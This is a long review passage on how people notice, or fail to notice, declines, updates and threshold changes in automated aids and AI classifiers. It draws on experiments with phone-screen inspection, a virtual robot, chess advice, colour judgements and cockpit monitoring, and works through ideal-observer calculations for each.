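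The timing of the reports supports this. By trial 40, the typical participant had about an even chance of having reported a 10-point loss, whether the aid started at 90% or 75%. If the decline began with the first monitored screen, the ideal observer's typical odds in favor of a decline at that point would be about 6 to 1 from the 90% start and less than 3 to 1 from the 75% start. An observer who waits for odds of 20 to 1 will falsely report a decline in a steady aid at most one time in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. The typical participant exceeded that rate within 100 trials at both starting levels, and by much more at 75%.

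A different comparison allows people the standard of evidence they chose. Imagine a counter who sees every error and decides once, after 100 cases, by reporting a decline if the errors reach a fixed number. If errors occur at random, no other rule can catch more declines for the same rate of false reports. The counter's results are close to those of the typical participant:

| | No loss | Loss of 5 points | Loss of 10 points |
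|---|---|---|---|
| Typical participant, 75% start | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| Counter who reports 28 or more errors | 28% | 70% | 94% |
| Typical participant, 90% start | 9% | 55% | 94% |
| Counter who reports 15 or more errors | 7% | 54% | 92% |

There are reasons to doubt the table's implication that the typical participant used the available evidence almost perfectly. The counter is given the exact starting reliability, whereas participants had to learn it from about 60 screens. With random errors, an estimate from 60 screens has a standard error of about 4 points for a 90% aid and almost 6 for a 75% aid, which is as large as the smaller decline. Tan and colleagues also call the error cues only "partly stochastic". If they spread the errors more evenly than chance would, participants had an easier task than the counter. The average over all participants was also worse than the typical participant's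 result, with false reports in about 18% of steady scenarios from a 90% start and reports of 86% of the 10-point losses.

A reviewer's own mistakes in checking screens slow detection further. Suppose a reviewer wrongly judges 5% of screens, regardless of what the aid says about them. When the aid's reliability falls from 90% to 80%, its agreement with the reviewer falls only from 86% to 77%. The reviewer then needs about 103 cases on average, instead of 67, to reach 20-to-1 evidence from these disagreements. A reviewer whose errors resemble the aid's would need even more cases, because the two would agree on many of the wrong outputs.

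So the data explain most of the missed 5-point declines and much of the delay in reporting larger ones. They do not explain why people reported declines on evidence of 3 to 1, or why some people were much readier to report than others. Those differences reflect how much evidence people chose to require. Whether they chose badly depends on the consequences, since a false report may waste an engineer's afternoon, while a missed decline may send scratched phones to customers for months. Lagging estimates of reliability, like those in the ship task, may also have contributed, but the first button press cannot show how a person's estimate changed beforehand.

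### A virtual robot and judgements made too early

In another experiment, the changes were much larger, but people still stopped watching long before they had enough evidence. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. The robot chose the correct bin 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

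In each trial, the student watched until they felt they understood the robot's reliability, then pressed a button. At that moment, the reliability abruptly rose or fell by 25 or 50 points, or stayed the same. The student pressed a trigger when they noticed a change, pressed it again when they were confident about the new level, and then reported an increase or a decrease. At each of these steps, they could instead indicate that they had perceived no change. Every student completed 27 of these trials, three for each pair of starting and final levels, plus ten with random levels to keep them from learning the three values.

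Students declared that they understood the new level after a median of only five to seven sorted objects, depending on the condition. Their final answers were correct in these proportions:

| Actual change | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 25 points | 48% |
| 50 points | 67% |

When the robot's reliability had not changed, the students still reported a change in 64% of trials. They were right barely more often than the third of the time expected from guessing randomly among the three answers.

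For a change from 75% to 25%, or the reverse, the ideal observer needs five or six objects on average to reach 20-to-1 evidence, which is about as long as the students watched. They still gave the wrong answer in about a third of these trials. For a 25-point change, the ideal observer needs 21 to 23 objects, or about a minute and a half at the robot's pace of four seconds per object. The students stopped after a third of that time or less, though they could have kept watching.

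Furuya and colleagues found no clear effect of the size or direction of the change on how soon students responded. Students who watched longer gave more correct answers, which fits the idea that many judged too early. However, the more careful students may also have been better at the task in other ways.

The researchers compared the students with simple counting rules and concluded that people did much worse than they should have. For example, when reliability rose from 50% to 75%, a rule that reports an increase after at least four successes in six would have been right 83% of the time, while the students were right 50% of the time. But this comparison leaves out the rule's false reports. The rule would also report an increase 34% of the time when the robot stayed at 50%. Another of their rules, which reports a decrease after five or fewer successes in seven, would catch 94% of real falls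 from 75% to 50%, but it would also report a fall in 56% of trials with a steady 75% robot. With so few observations, a counting rule can only catch more changes by making more false reports.

Besides making false reports, people may fail to respond to a real decline. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying trust calibration while people use an AI system, the human-side measure did not change at all after 16 of 25 degradations of the machine, for experts and non-experts alike. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the phone-screen and robot experiments knew that reporting a change was part of the job, and changes were common. A reviewer who expects a classifier to keep working, and whose job is to clear a queue of cases, has less reason to look for changes.

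### Keeping count

Tan and colleagues recommend, but did not test, interfaces that summarise an aid's past performance and show early trends, as well as training in recognising subtle declines. A display of past errors would spare reviewers from remembering them. It could also give every reviewer the same standard for reporting, as statistical control charts do by applying a fixed rule to a running count. But evidence would still accumulate only as cases are checked, so even a perfect display would usually need several hundred checked cases to show a fall from 75% to 70%.

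A reviewer can need far fewer checks when counting only the type of error that increased. At the bank, where detection fell from 80% to 50%, reliability dropped by only 0.3 percentage points. An ideal observer who counted every error in a random sample of all payments would need to check about 15,000 payments to reach 20-to-1 evidence of the decline. An observer who counted missed frauds among unflagged payments would need to check only about 1,900, because the share of frauds among those payments rises by a factor of 2.5. This count excludes false alarms, which make up most of the bank's errors and did not change, so they would no longer obscure the rise in missed frauds.

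## Chess, colour judgement and updated models: whether decisions adapt when advice changes

A reviewer who never reports that a classifier has got worse may still respond to its advice differently, for example by overruling it more often. The ship and phone-screen experiments mainly measured what people believed or reported about an aid. To find out whether decisions adapt, researchers need to compare a person's final decision with the aid's advice and with the decision they would have made alone.

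### Chess puzzles with advice that turned bad

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*, describe an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess worked through 30 puzzles with an AI assistant. For each puzzle, the player chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose a final move. The player then learned whether the final move was advantageous, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Good final moves earned points, bad ones lost them, and a high total brought a cash bonus.

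For 50 of the players, the AI suggested the best available move in 80% of the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the last ten. In the other puzzles it suggested the seventh-best move, which was always disadvantageous. The other 50 players had the 20% rate first and the 80% rate second. The change was abrupt and, at 60 percentage points, as large as the biggest drop in the ship experiments.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data. These are the results for the players whose AI got worse:

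| Puzzles | AI's accuracy | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

Immediately after the change, players did about as well as someone who accepted every suggestion. By the last five puzzles, some had begun to reject suggestions. The AI was right only about 20% of the time, so at least 13% of final moves must have been good moves that players chose over a bad suggestion.

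The players' first choices showed no comparable drop. The change in final moves differed sharply between the two groups, while the change in first moves did not differ clearly (*p* = 0.67). This makes it unlikely that the later puzzles were harder or that the players were tired.

However, Liu doesn't give the raw share of good first moves, so we can't tell how badly the players responded. A player who finds a good move 50% of the time alone and ends up at 21% has been misled by the AI, whereas one who finds a good move 20% of the time alone has only lost its help. First choices would be steady in both cases. The fall of 49 points therefore combines the loss of good advice, which players couldn't prevent, with the harm from following bad advice, which they could have avoided.

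The same problem affects Liu's measure of recovery. In the last five puzzles, only four (8.3%) of the 48 players who had done well enough beforehand to be included regained at least 90% of their earlier performance. But the players had achieved that earlier performance with help from an AI that was 80% accurate. A player who scored 70% with its help and 40% alone would drop to about 40% by ignoring all the bad advice, and would count as not having recovered.

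The players also had little time and incomplete evidence. The ideal observer from the phone-screen task, who sees every error, would have 20-to-1 evidence of the decline after about four puzzles. The players received feedback only on their final move, so they learned directly whether a suggestion was good only if they accepted it. People who stop following an aid in such a task also stop learning about it, which could make a later repair harder to discover than the original failure.

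Liu also analysed two experiments for which people's answers before the AI's advice are available. In one, 244 people judged works of art. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years of dermatology experience judged skin cases. Each person saw 24 cases, and the AI was wrong on five. These were isolated errors, with no planned change in the error rate. On those five cases, the share of correct answers fell from 51% before the advice to 34% after it in art, and from 51% to 44% in dermatology.

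In the art experiment, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). If researchers examine only the AI's errors, a reviewer who rejects more advice, whether it is right or wrong, can seem to have adapted successfully, but successful adaptation also requires accepting the advice that is still good.

### Colour judgements with gradual changes

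Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada studied slower changes. Participants decided whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid. The ratio between the colours was 51 to 49. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another.

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) reported in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* that stated trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. Trust rose in a further group, whose aid improved from 70% to 100% reliability. They concluded that trust is hard to restore once people have used an unreliable system.

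*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) measured use of the aid directly, as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer. The 80 participants, 40 in each group, gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. The aid's reliability changed by 10 points after every 50 images. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong, but they received no outcome feedback.

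Participants tended to use the improving aid more, by about 2 percentage points per step, and the deteriorating aid less, by about 3 points per step. Neither trend was statistically clear on its own, but the difference between them was. Final accuracy also rose and fell with the aid's reliability. Stated trust did not clearly change in either group.

It is tempting to conclude that people sensed the change without being able to express it. But use can follow reliability even if people learn nothing. Suppose a person feels sure about half of the images and gets 90% of those right, and gets 50% of the others right. When the aid disagrees, they switch 10% of the time if they feel sure and 60% of the time if they don't. With this fixed habit, and an aid whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the results are:

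| | Aid is 100% reliable | Aid is 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements per 100 images | 30 | 50 |
| Disagreements where the person felt unsure | 25 | 25 |
| Share of disagreements in which the person switches | 52% | 35% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 85.5% | 68% |

A perfect aid disagrees only with wrong answers, and the person felt unsure about most of those. An aid that guesses disagrees just as often with answers the person feels sure about, so the person switches less often. The example's 17-point drop is similar to the 15 points that the measured trend implies over five steps. Holland and colleagues did not test this explanation, but because it could account for the drop, falling use does not prove adaptation. In a task with two options, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so a person who had fully adapted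 would stop switching.

Without feedback, people can still learn something from how often an aid agrees with them. If a person's accuracy is *a*, the aid's reliability is *r* and their errors are independent, then

share of agreement = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*)

When the aid's reliability *r* changes, agreement changes by 2*a* − 1 times as much, where *a* is the person's own accuracy. For a person who is right 70% of the time, a 10-point drop in reliability lowers agreement by only 4 points. For a person who is right half the time, agreement stays at 50% however reliable the aid is. Agreement is therefore least informative on hard tasks, where people most need an aid.

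### What feedback changed in the colour task

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the schedule with 80 participants who saw the right answer after every image. Participants' stated trust still did not follow the aid's reliability. The group that started with the perfect aid reported higher trust throughout, with no sign that the gap changed as its aid got worse and the other group's improved.

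| Experiment | Feedback | Stated trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, 50–100% groups | No | Fell in both groups | Accuracy followed the aid |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Steady and similar in both groups | Use and final accuracy followed the aid |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Steady, but higher after a reliable start | Accuracy followed the aid |

Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, since trust had fallen in the first experiment. The comparison is weak, because trust was also steady without feedback in the second experiment. The three experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether participants answered before seeing the advice.

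With feedback, performance followed the aid more closely in the group that started with a perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as complacency, in which people decide early that the aid is good and then examine its advice less. They may be right, but they did not measure use of the aid directly. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* points to a related risk with aids of constant quality, because feedback in that experiment raised people's confidence with both a better and a worse aid.

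These results seem to conflict with the ship experiments, where students' estimates of the aid's accuracy changed with its reliability. The Dalhousie participants instead rated how much they agreed that they could trust the system. People may answer a general question about trust from their first impression, even if they could give a more up-to-date estimate of accuracy.

### Consistently wrong advice, with and without feedback

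*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests feedback better, because one of its experiments assigned feedback at random. There, 420 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions with two options each, then received advice on five of them. Some students discussed each of those five with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Others saw only a one-line hint.

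On the first four questions, the advice was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it was wrong for everyone and opposed the correct answer that the student had been most sure of, with an average confidence of 95%. For students with a consistently wrong adviser, nothing had changed. For the others, the fifth question was an abrupt failure after a perfect record. These are the shares who gave up their correct answer:

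| | Earlier advice always right | Earlier advice always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint without feedback | 19% | 16% |

In conversations, feedback strongly affected whether students responded to the model's record. Without it, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. But after students had seen four correct answers confirmed, the model persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon a fifth correct answer. Outcome feedback protects people from an adviser with a bad record, but it can make them more vulnerable when a good adviser starts making errors.

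Two earlier experiments by Jones and colleagues used the questions that students were least sure about for the final test. Among the 123 students who received feedback, 95% of those for whom the model had always been right followed it on the final test, as did 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. Among the 128 students who received no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Most students therefore followed the model on a question they knew little about, even after feedback had confirmed that all four of its earlier answers were wrong.

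When no answer was shown, the students could not learn whether the model was helpful from how often it agreed with them, either. By design, they had been right on two of the first four questions, and the model agreed with them on two in either case. They could still judge its arguments. On the first question in the experiment without feedback, when the model opposed a student's answer, it persuaded the student 88% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 54% of the time if it was arguing for a falsehood.

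Afterwards, students in that experiment rated how often the model had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without feedback, the average rating was 3.0 for the model that was always right, and 4.0 for both the model that was right half the time and the one that was always wrong. With feedback, the average for the always-wrong model was 5.6. So students without feedback had noticed some errors, but their reliance on the model did not change systematically from one question to the next.

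Reviewing a classifier's label is closer to the hint condition, where wrong advice persuaded fewer people. But a language model can also explain a wrong answer convincingly, which may make reviewers less suspicious of an implausible label.

### Updates that move errors to new cases

People may check only the cases where they expect an aid to fail, like the bank's reviewer who had learned to be careful with online purchases. An update can make those expectations obsolete. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls an update compatible if it fits the user's earlier experience with the system.

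*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which people labelled objects with help from a classifier. They could accept its recommendation or have the right answer computed at a cost. The classifier's errors followed a pattern that people could learn, such as failing on blue squares. It was correct 80% of the time until an update after 75 of the 150 rounds raised its accuracy to 85%.

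A compatible update introduced no new errors. For example, a classifier that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. An incompatible update reached the same accuracy but made errors on objects that the old classifier had labelled correctly. Compatible updates improved the joint performance of people and classifier. After an incompatible update, joint performance fell, then stabilised again as people learned the new pattern of errors.

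Suppose the old classifier judges 1,000 objects, getting all 200 blue squares wrong and the other 800 objects right. Its user has learned to check every blue square, which they do without mistakes, and to accept the classifier's answer on everything else.

| | Old classifier | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Errors among the 200 cases the user checks | 200 | 150 | 0 |
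| Errors among the 800 cases the user accepts | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Correct final decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 |

With the incompatible update, the classifier makes 50 fewer errors, but the user now misses 150 errors, having missed none before. The user also still checks 200 blue squares that no longer need checking. If the new errors follow a visible pattern, the user can learn it and recover, but no simple rule will find errors scattered among the 800 other objects.

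A user who tracked only overall accuracy, as in the delta rule, would have reason to trust the incompatible update more than the old classifier. A more useful figure is the share of cases the old classifier got right that the update also gets right. This share is 100% for the compatible update and 81% (650 of 800) for the incompatible one.

Bansal and colleagues found that the machine learning algorithms of the time did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed retraining models with an extra penalty for new errors. The penalty can reduce the gain in accuracy, so a developer has to choose how much of that gain to give up to suit users' existing habits.

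### Whether people notice an update

In a later experiment, *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice an unannounced change of model. The 252 participants used face recognition to help them identify people in American Civil War portraits. Each participant searched for matches to eight photographs, and for each search the program randomly used a model from 2017 or one from 2021. After every search except the first, participants said whether the model seemed the same as in the previous search.

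The old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20, but the new one found more of the correct matches. Although the comparison screen displayed the number of results from both searches, participants correctly judged whether the model had changed only 49% of the time. They said it had changed in 57% of the comparisons where it had and 62% of those where it had not.

The figures show that participants tended to say "different" whether or not the model had changed, and could not tell the two situations apart. Mohanty and colleagues instead describe them as better at identifying changes than at recognising that the model was the same. Participants judged mostly by how accurate the results seemed, and the photograph usually changed from one search to the next, so an easier portrait could make the model seem better. On average, they did rate the new model as more accurate,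 without knowing which one they were using.

The experiment does not test the harm that Bansal and colleagues found, because the participants were new to the system and had no long-established habits that an update could disrupt. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the danger is greatest for users who already know a system and feel confident in its performance. It calls the difficulty of understanding how an update has changed a system "update opacity".

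Telling such users that accuracy has risen from 80% to 85% could make their decisions worse by encouraging them to accept more. They need to know which formerly safe cases the classifier now gets wrong. If nobody can tell them, they could check some of the cases they normally accept. In the example with 1,000 objects, the incompatible update gets nearly one in five of those cases wrong, so checking 15 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one new error.

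## Flight simulators: how reliability and type of error change what people check

In the ship, chess and colour experiments, people received advice on every case. A reviewer of alerts also has to decide whether to check cases the classifier did not flag, usually while doing other work. Experiments in simulated cockpits test this. Participants fly an aircraft while automation monitors for engine faults or other traffic, and they can discover what it missed only by checking themselves. Most of these experiments keep the automation's error rates constant for each participant. The best-known one also includes abrupt, repeated changes in how many faults the automation detects.

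### The engine-gauge experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people did three jobs at once over four 30-minute sessions. They steered with a joystick, managed the fuel, and supervised automation that monitored the engine gauges.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier version of the gauge task with 24 people. The pointers on four gauges fluctuated around the middle, and 16 times in every ten minutes one of them shifted away from its usual centre. If the automation detected this fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to press the right key before the fault disappeared.

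The 1992 version used these schedules:

| Schedule | Faults the automation detected per ten minutes | Faults left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Varying | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The researchers called this percentage the automation's reliability, but it is a detection rate, and the errors in question were all misses. They told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, and warned them that the automation was imperfect and they had to catch what it missed.

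In the first ten minutes of the 1992 version, the groups did not clearly differ. After that, people with the varying schedule caught more of the faults the automation missed. They caught over 80% after the fourth block, while detection under the constant schedules stayed low. In the 1993 experiment, people with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes. However, when gauge monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently under every schedule, so the faults were easy enough to see when people looked for them.

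In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 version, the automation suddenly stopped detecting any faults. People who had worked with automation of constant reliability improved during this period, but they still caught fewer faults than people whose automation had varied in reliability. Both groups had done similarly well when they monitored the gauges manually at the start, so initial skill does not explain the gap.

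Surprisingly, whether the constant automation detected 87.5% or 56% of the faults made no clear difference. The experiment divided 24 people among the schedules, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the varying group's advantage was large enough to detect.

### Why a steady record lets checking lapse

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result in 1992 from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and the attitude hardens each time the device behaves the same way. People have reason to revise that attitude when automation misses two faults in one block and seven in the next, but not when its error rate stays constant.

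In this task, a fault that neither the automation nor the participant noticed went away, so participants who checked less also saw fewer of the automation's errors. Suppose the automation detects 9 of 16 faults. A participant who catches 80% of the other seven will see it succeed in 9 of about 14.6 faults, or 62%. One who catches only a third of them will see it succeed in 9 of about 11.3, or 79%. This higher success rate seems to give the less attentive participant good reason to check even less.

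*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reports a simulation that reproduced both the lapse under automation and the effect of varying the automation's reliability. Connectionist models consist of simple linked units whose connections change with experience. The result suggests that gradual learning could account for the lapse, without a fixed attitude of the kind Langer described.

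The experimenters measured how many faults people caught, which doesn't show how well people notice drifting errors. Someone can stay watchful without realising that the detection rate alternates. The changes were also large, at 31 percentage points every ten minutes. If a classifier declined by the same amount over a year, each week would resemble the last, and its reviewers' experience would be closer to that of people on the constant schedule. Neither version tested such a slow decline.

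The result also doesn't justify making a good classifier less consistent on purpose. On the varying schedule, the automation detected an average of 11.5 of 16 faults. If the participant caught 80% of the rest, together they would catch 15.1. Automation that consistently detected 14 would do at least as well if the participant caught 55% of the faults it missed. The varying group had better combined results in 1992, but the researchers compared it with the two constant groups together, whose automation also averaged 11.5.

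### Lapsed attention or sensible effort?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency and automation bias as the result of paying too little attention to the evidence behind the automation's output. People have to divide their attention between steering, fuel and the gauges, and automation makes the gauges seem the safest to check less often. Someone who stops looking at them will overlook faults that the automation has missed, and may act on a false warning without checking it.

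This account fits the finding that complacency disappeared when people had no other task. It also makes complacency harder to blame on inexperience. According to the review, both novices and experts become complacent, simple practice does not cure it, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

But shifting attention away from a task that a machine does fairly well may be the sensible choice, and the experimenters had even asked participants to concentrate on steering and fuel. Missed faults alone cannot show that someone checked too little, because a person who divides limited attention as well as possible will still miss some.

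Suppose one glance reveals whether any gauge is off-centre. Since a fault lasts ten seconds, a participant who glances every ten seconds catches every fault, and one who glances every 30 seconds catches a third of them. The faster rate requires 40 more glances per ten-minute block.

| | Automation misses 2 faults | Automation misses 7 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Caught with a glance every 30 seconds | 0.7 | 2.3 |
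| Caught with a glance every 10 seconds | 2 | 7 |
| Extra glances for each extra fault caught | 30 | about 9 |

How much a participant should check depends on the value of a caught fault as well as on the aid's error rate. If catching a fault is worth more than the steering lost to 30 glances, the participant should glance every ten seconds with either aid. If it is worth the steering lost to 20 glances, glancing that often is worthwhile only with the worse aid.

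*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) takes this approach further by assigning costs to different ways of dividing attention and working out the best one. In that model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but improved with time. This fits poorly with the complacency account, under which we would expect their monitoring to get worse as they grew used to the system.

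The 1992 results do not fit well with the opposing view that people looked away from the gauges to do something more valuable. Doing so should have improved their steering or fuel management, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either task. The varying group also caught more faults than people whose automation always missed seven per block, although the varying group had less to gain from checking on average. People may have saved effort in ways that the scores did not measure, but a simple trade between tasks does not explain the pattern.

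To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to measure looking itself, for example with an eye tracker or by covering the gauges until the participant clicks on them. They could then compare the number of looks with the best number for the task, given the time each look takes from other tasks and the value of a caught fault. Changing the stakes would also help. If the experimenter doubled the payment for each caught fault and people began checking at the new best rate, their earlier neglect would look like a reasonable choice. If they still checked too little and gained nothing elsewhere, complacency would be the better description. A record of looks would also identify people who looked at a faulty gauge but didn't register the fault, who can't be distinguished in the present data from people who never looked.

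Some later evidence suggests that people do weigh trade-offs. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) asked 125 people to combine a steering task with a search for threats in images. Participants accepted some loss of accuracy in the search so that they could give more attention to steering, and their behaviour moved toward a calculated optimum, though Schuler cautions that this optimum still needs testing. People can still use automation badly, however. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on decision aids, found that people with an aid performed far worse than they would have if they had made the best use of its advice, whatever format the advice came in.

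### Misses and false alarms change different habits

In the gauge task, the only automation errors that mattered were misses. Alerting systems usually produce false alarms as well, and people learn different things from each. A false alarm is evidence that flags are unreliable, so it should reduce compliance with them. Repeated false alarms can produce the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond late or not at all. A miss is evidence that silence is unsafe, so it should reduce reliance on silence and lead people to check more unflagged cases.

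Schuler combined results from earlier experiments and found that people more often acted on alerts without checking when precision was higher (fitted slope 0.74). They more often left unflagged cases unchecked when a larger share of those cases was truly clear (slope 0.89). People also checked the evidence more often when automation performed worse, and there was weak evidence (*p* = 0.08) that their checking depended more on how accurate the automation was when it gave no alert than when it gave one.

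The two lessons can pull in opposite directions even when overall reliability is the same. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots keep a cursor inside a target while watching a display of nearby aircraft. An alert warned of any that would come too close. One experiment, with 12 pilots, set the alert to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. A second experiment used a lower threshold. These are the figures for the simple on-off alert, over 80 aircraft:

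| | Neutral threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts flagged | 36 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Reliability | 75% | 75% |
| Precision | 78% | 72% |
| Unflagged aircraft that were in conflict | 29% | 18% |

With the lower threshold, pilots complied less with the alert but did better at the steering task. Wickens and Colcombe had expected this, because a pilot who can count on being alerted has less need to keep looking at the traffic. Pilots also judged conflicts more accurately. Responding more slowly to alerts can help with this, since an approaching aircraft's path becomes easier to judge as it gets nearer. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers had some justification for accepting more false alarms to avoid misses, at least at the four-to-one ratio they tested.

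However, false alarms can also make people less willing to rely on an aid when it raises no alarm. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) summarises an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) that compared two very poor aids. One detected only 20% of events but raised no false alarms. The other detected every event but also raised an alarm in 80% of cases with no event. If events and non-events were equally common, both aids would be right 60% of the time.

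The aid that missed events made people less willing to rely on its silence but did not affect compliance, their willingness to act on its alarms. The aid that raised false alarms reduced both. (Zuniga and colleagues swap the terms and call agreement with silence "compliance".) The drop in reliance on silence is odd in the second case, because an aid that detects every event is always right when it is silent, so people gained nothing by checking the cases it did not flag.

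A possible reason is that false alarms are more noticeable. A person has to respond to an alarm and then finds nothing wrong, whereas a miss may go unseen. People who have noticed many errors may lose confidence in the whole system, including the part that works. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by making misses and false alarms equally noticeable. In the experiment, 68 people monitored drones using an aid that warned of collisions and was prone to one error or the other.

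Trust fell by a similar amount with both kinds of error, but people complied with alarms more when the aid tended to miss collisions and relied on its silence more when it tended to raise false alarms. This result is consistent with the idea that false alarms do wider damage when they are easier to notice, but Jackson and colleagues compared two aids whose errors were equally noticeable, so they did not test the effect of noticeability.

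### When the threshold moves

The cockpit experiments compared different thresholds but did not change the threshold while people were working, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would respond if an administrator changed a classifier's threshold.

Zuniga and colleagues compared the widest range. Sixty students operated a simulated drill and could earn a bonus by switching to another screen whenever a cart there was ready, which a tone was supposed to announce. There were four versions of the alarm, with these rates:

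| Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 67% | 3% |
| 75% | 5% |
| 85% | 10% |
| 91% | 15% |

All four alarms separated ready carts from unready ones about equally well, so they differed mainly in threshold. Psychologists measure this ability with *d*′. To calculate it, they convert the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to standard deviations of a normal curve, then subtract the second from the first. The second alarm's detection rate of 75% converts to 0.67 and its false-alarm rate of 5% to −1.64, so its *d*′ is about 2.3.

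Students responded to about 97% of alarms, with no clear difference between the four versions. They made more prompted checks with the lower thresholds only because there were more alarms. The number of unprompted checks did not clearly differ either, even though one version missed a third of the ready carts and another missed 9%. This experiment reproduced neither of the usual effects.

The stakes probably explain this. Students earned 3 points per second for drilling and 100 for responding to a ready cart. A two-second check meant giving up about 6 points of drilling, so it was worthwhile whenever the chance of a ready cart exceeded 6%. Most alarms were correct in every version, so answering nearly all of them was always good policy. The researchers also point out that students were not explicitly told about misses. As in the ship experiments, unchanged behaviour therefore does not show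 that people noticed nothing.

After a threshold moves, people learn different things depending on which outputs they check. Suppose the pilots' alert switched from the lower threshold to the neutral one mid-flight. Over 80 aircraft, false alarms would fall from 16 to 10, and a pilot who checked every alert could see the improvement. Misses would rise from 4 to 10, but a pilot who checked one in five unflagged aircraft would find about two misses, compared with about one before the switch. Chance could easily produce that difference.

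Such a pilot would have good reason to trust the alerts more and little evidence that a problem had become more likely when there was no alert. The reviewer at the bank that raised its threshold would be in the same position. Precision would rise, but the share of unflagged payments that were fraudulent would roughly double, to one in 246. The reviewer would see only the rise in precision from the flagged payments.

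People can learn the accuracy of alerts and the accuracy of silence separately if they get the right information. Participants in Schuler's experiments did so with feedback on each trial, and those who also received figures on how likely each output was to be correct adjusted slightly faster. An administrator who changes a threshold usually has test results for the old and new settings, so telling reviewers both accuracy figures on the day of the change would take little effort. With unannounced drift, nobody has up-to-date figures to give them.

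### Returning the task to people

If people's attention drifts from an automated task, an organisation can hand the task back to them from time to time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this with the flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel for three 30-minute sessions while automation watched the engine. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly took over.

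Both arrangements improved people's monitoring of the automation. The selective version takes less time away from people who are already watchful, but it requires continually measuring how well each person is monitoring. Experimenters can do this in a simulator because they know about every fault, but an organisation would need cases with known answers to do it at work.

The improvement could have several causes. At the 1992 version's fault rate, a participant would deal with 16 faults in ten minutes of manual monitoring, compared with the two or seven that the automation missed. Manual monitoring would therefore let participants practise recognising faults and remind them how often faults occur. It would also make them look at the gauges again, which may be enough to restore a lapsed habit. The simulation in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* also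 reproduced the benefit of returning control, so that benefit too could come from ordinary learning.

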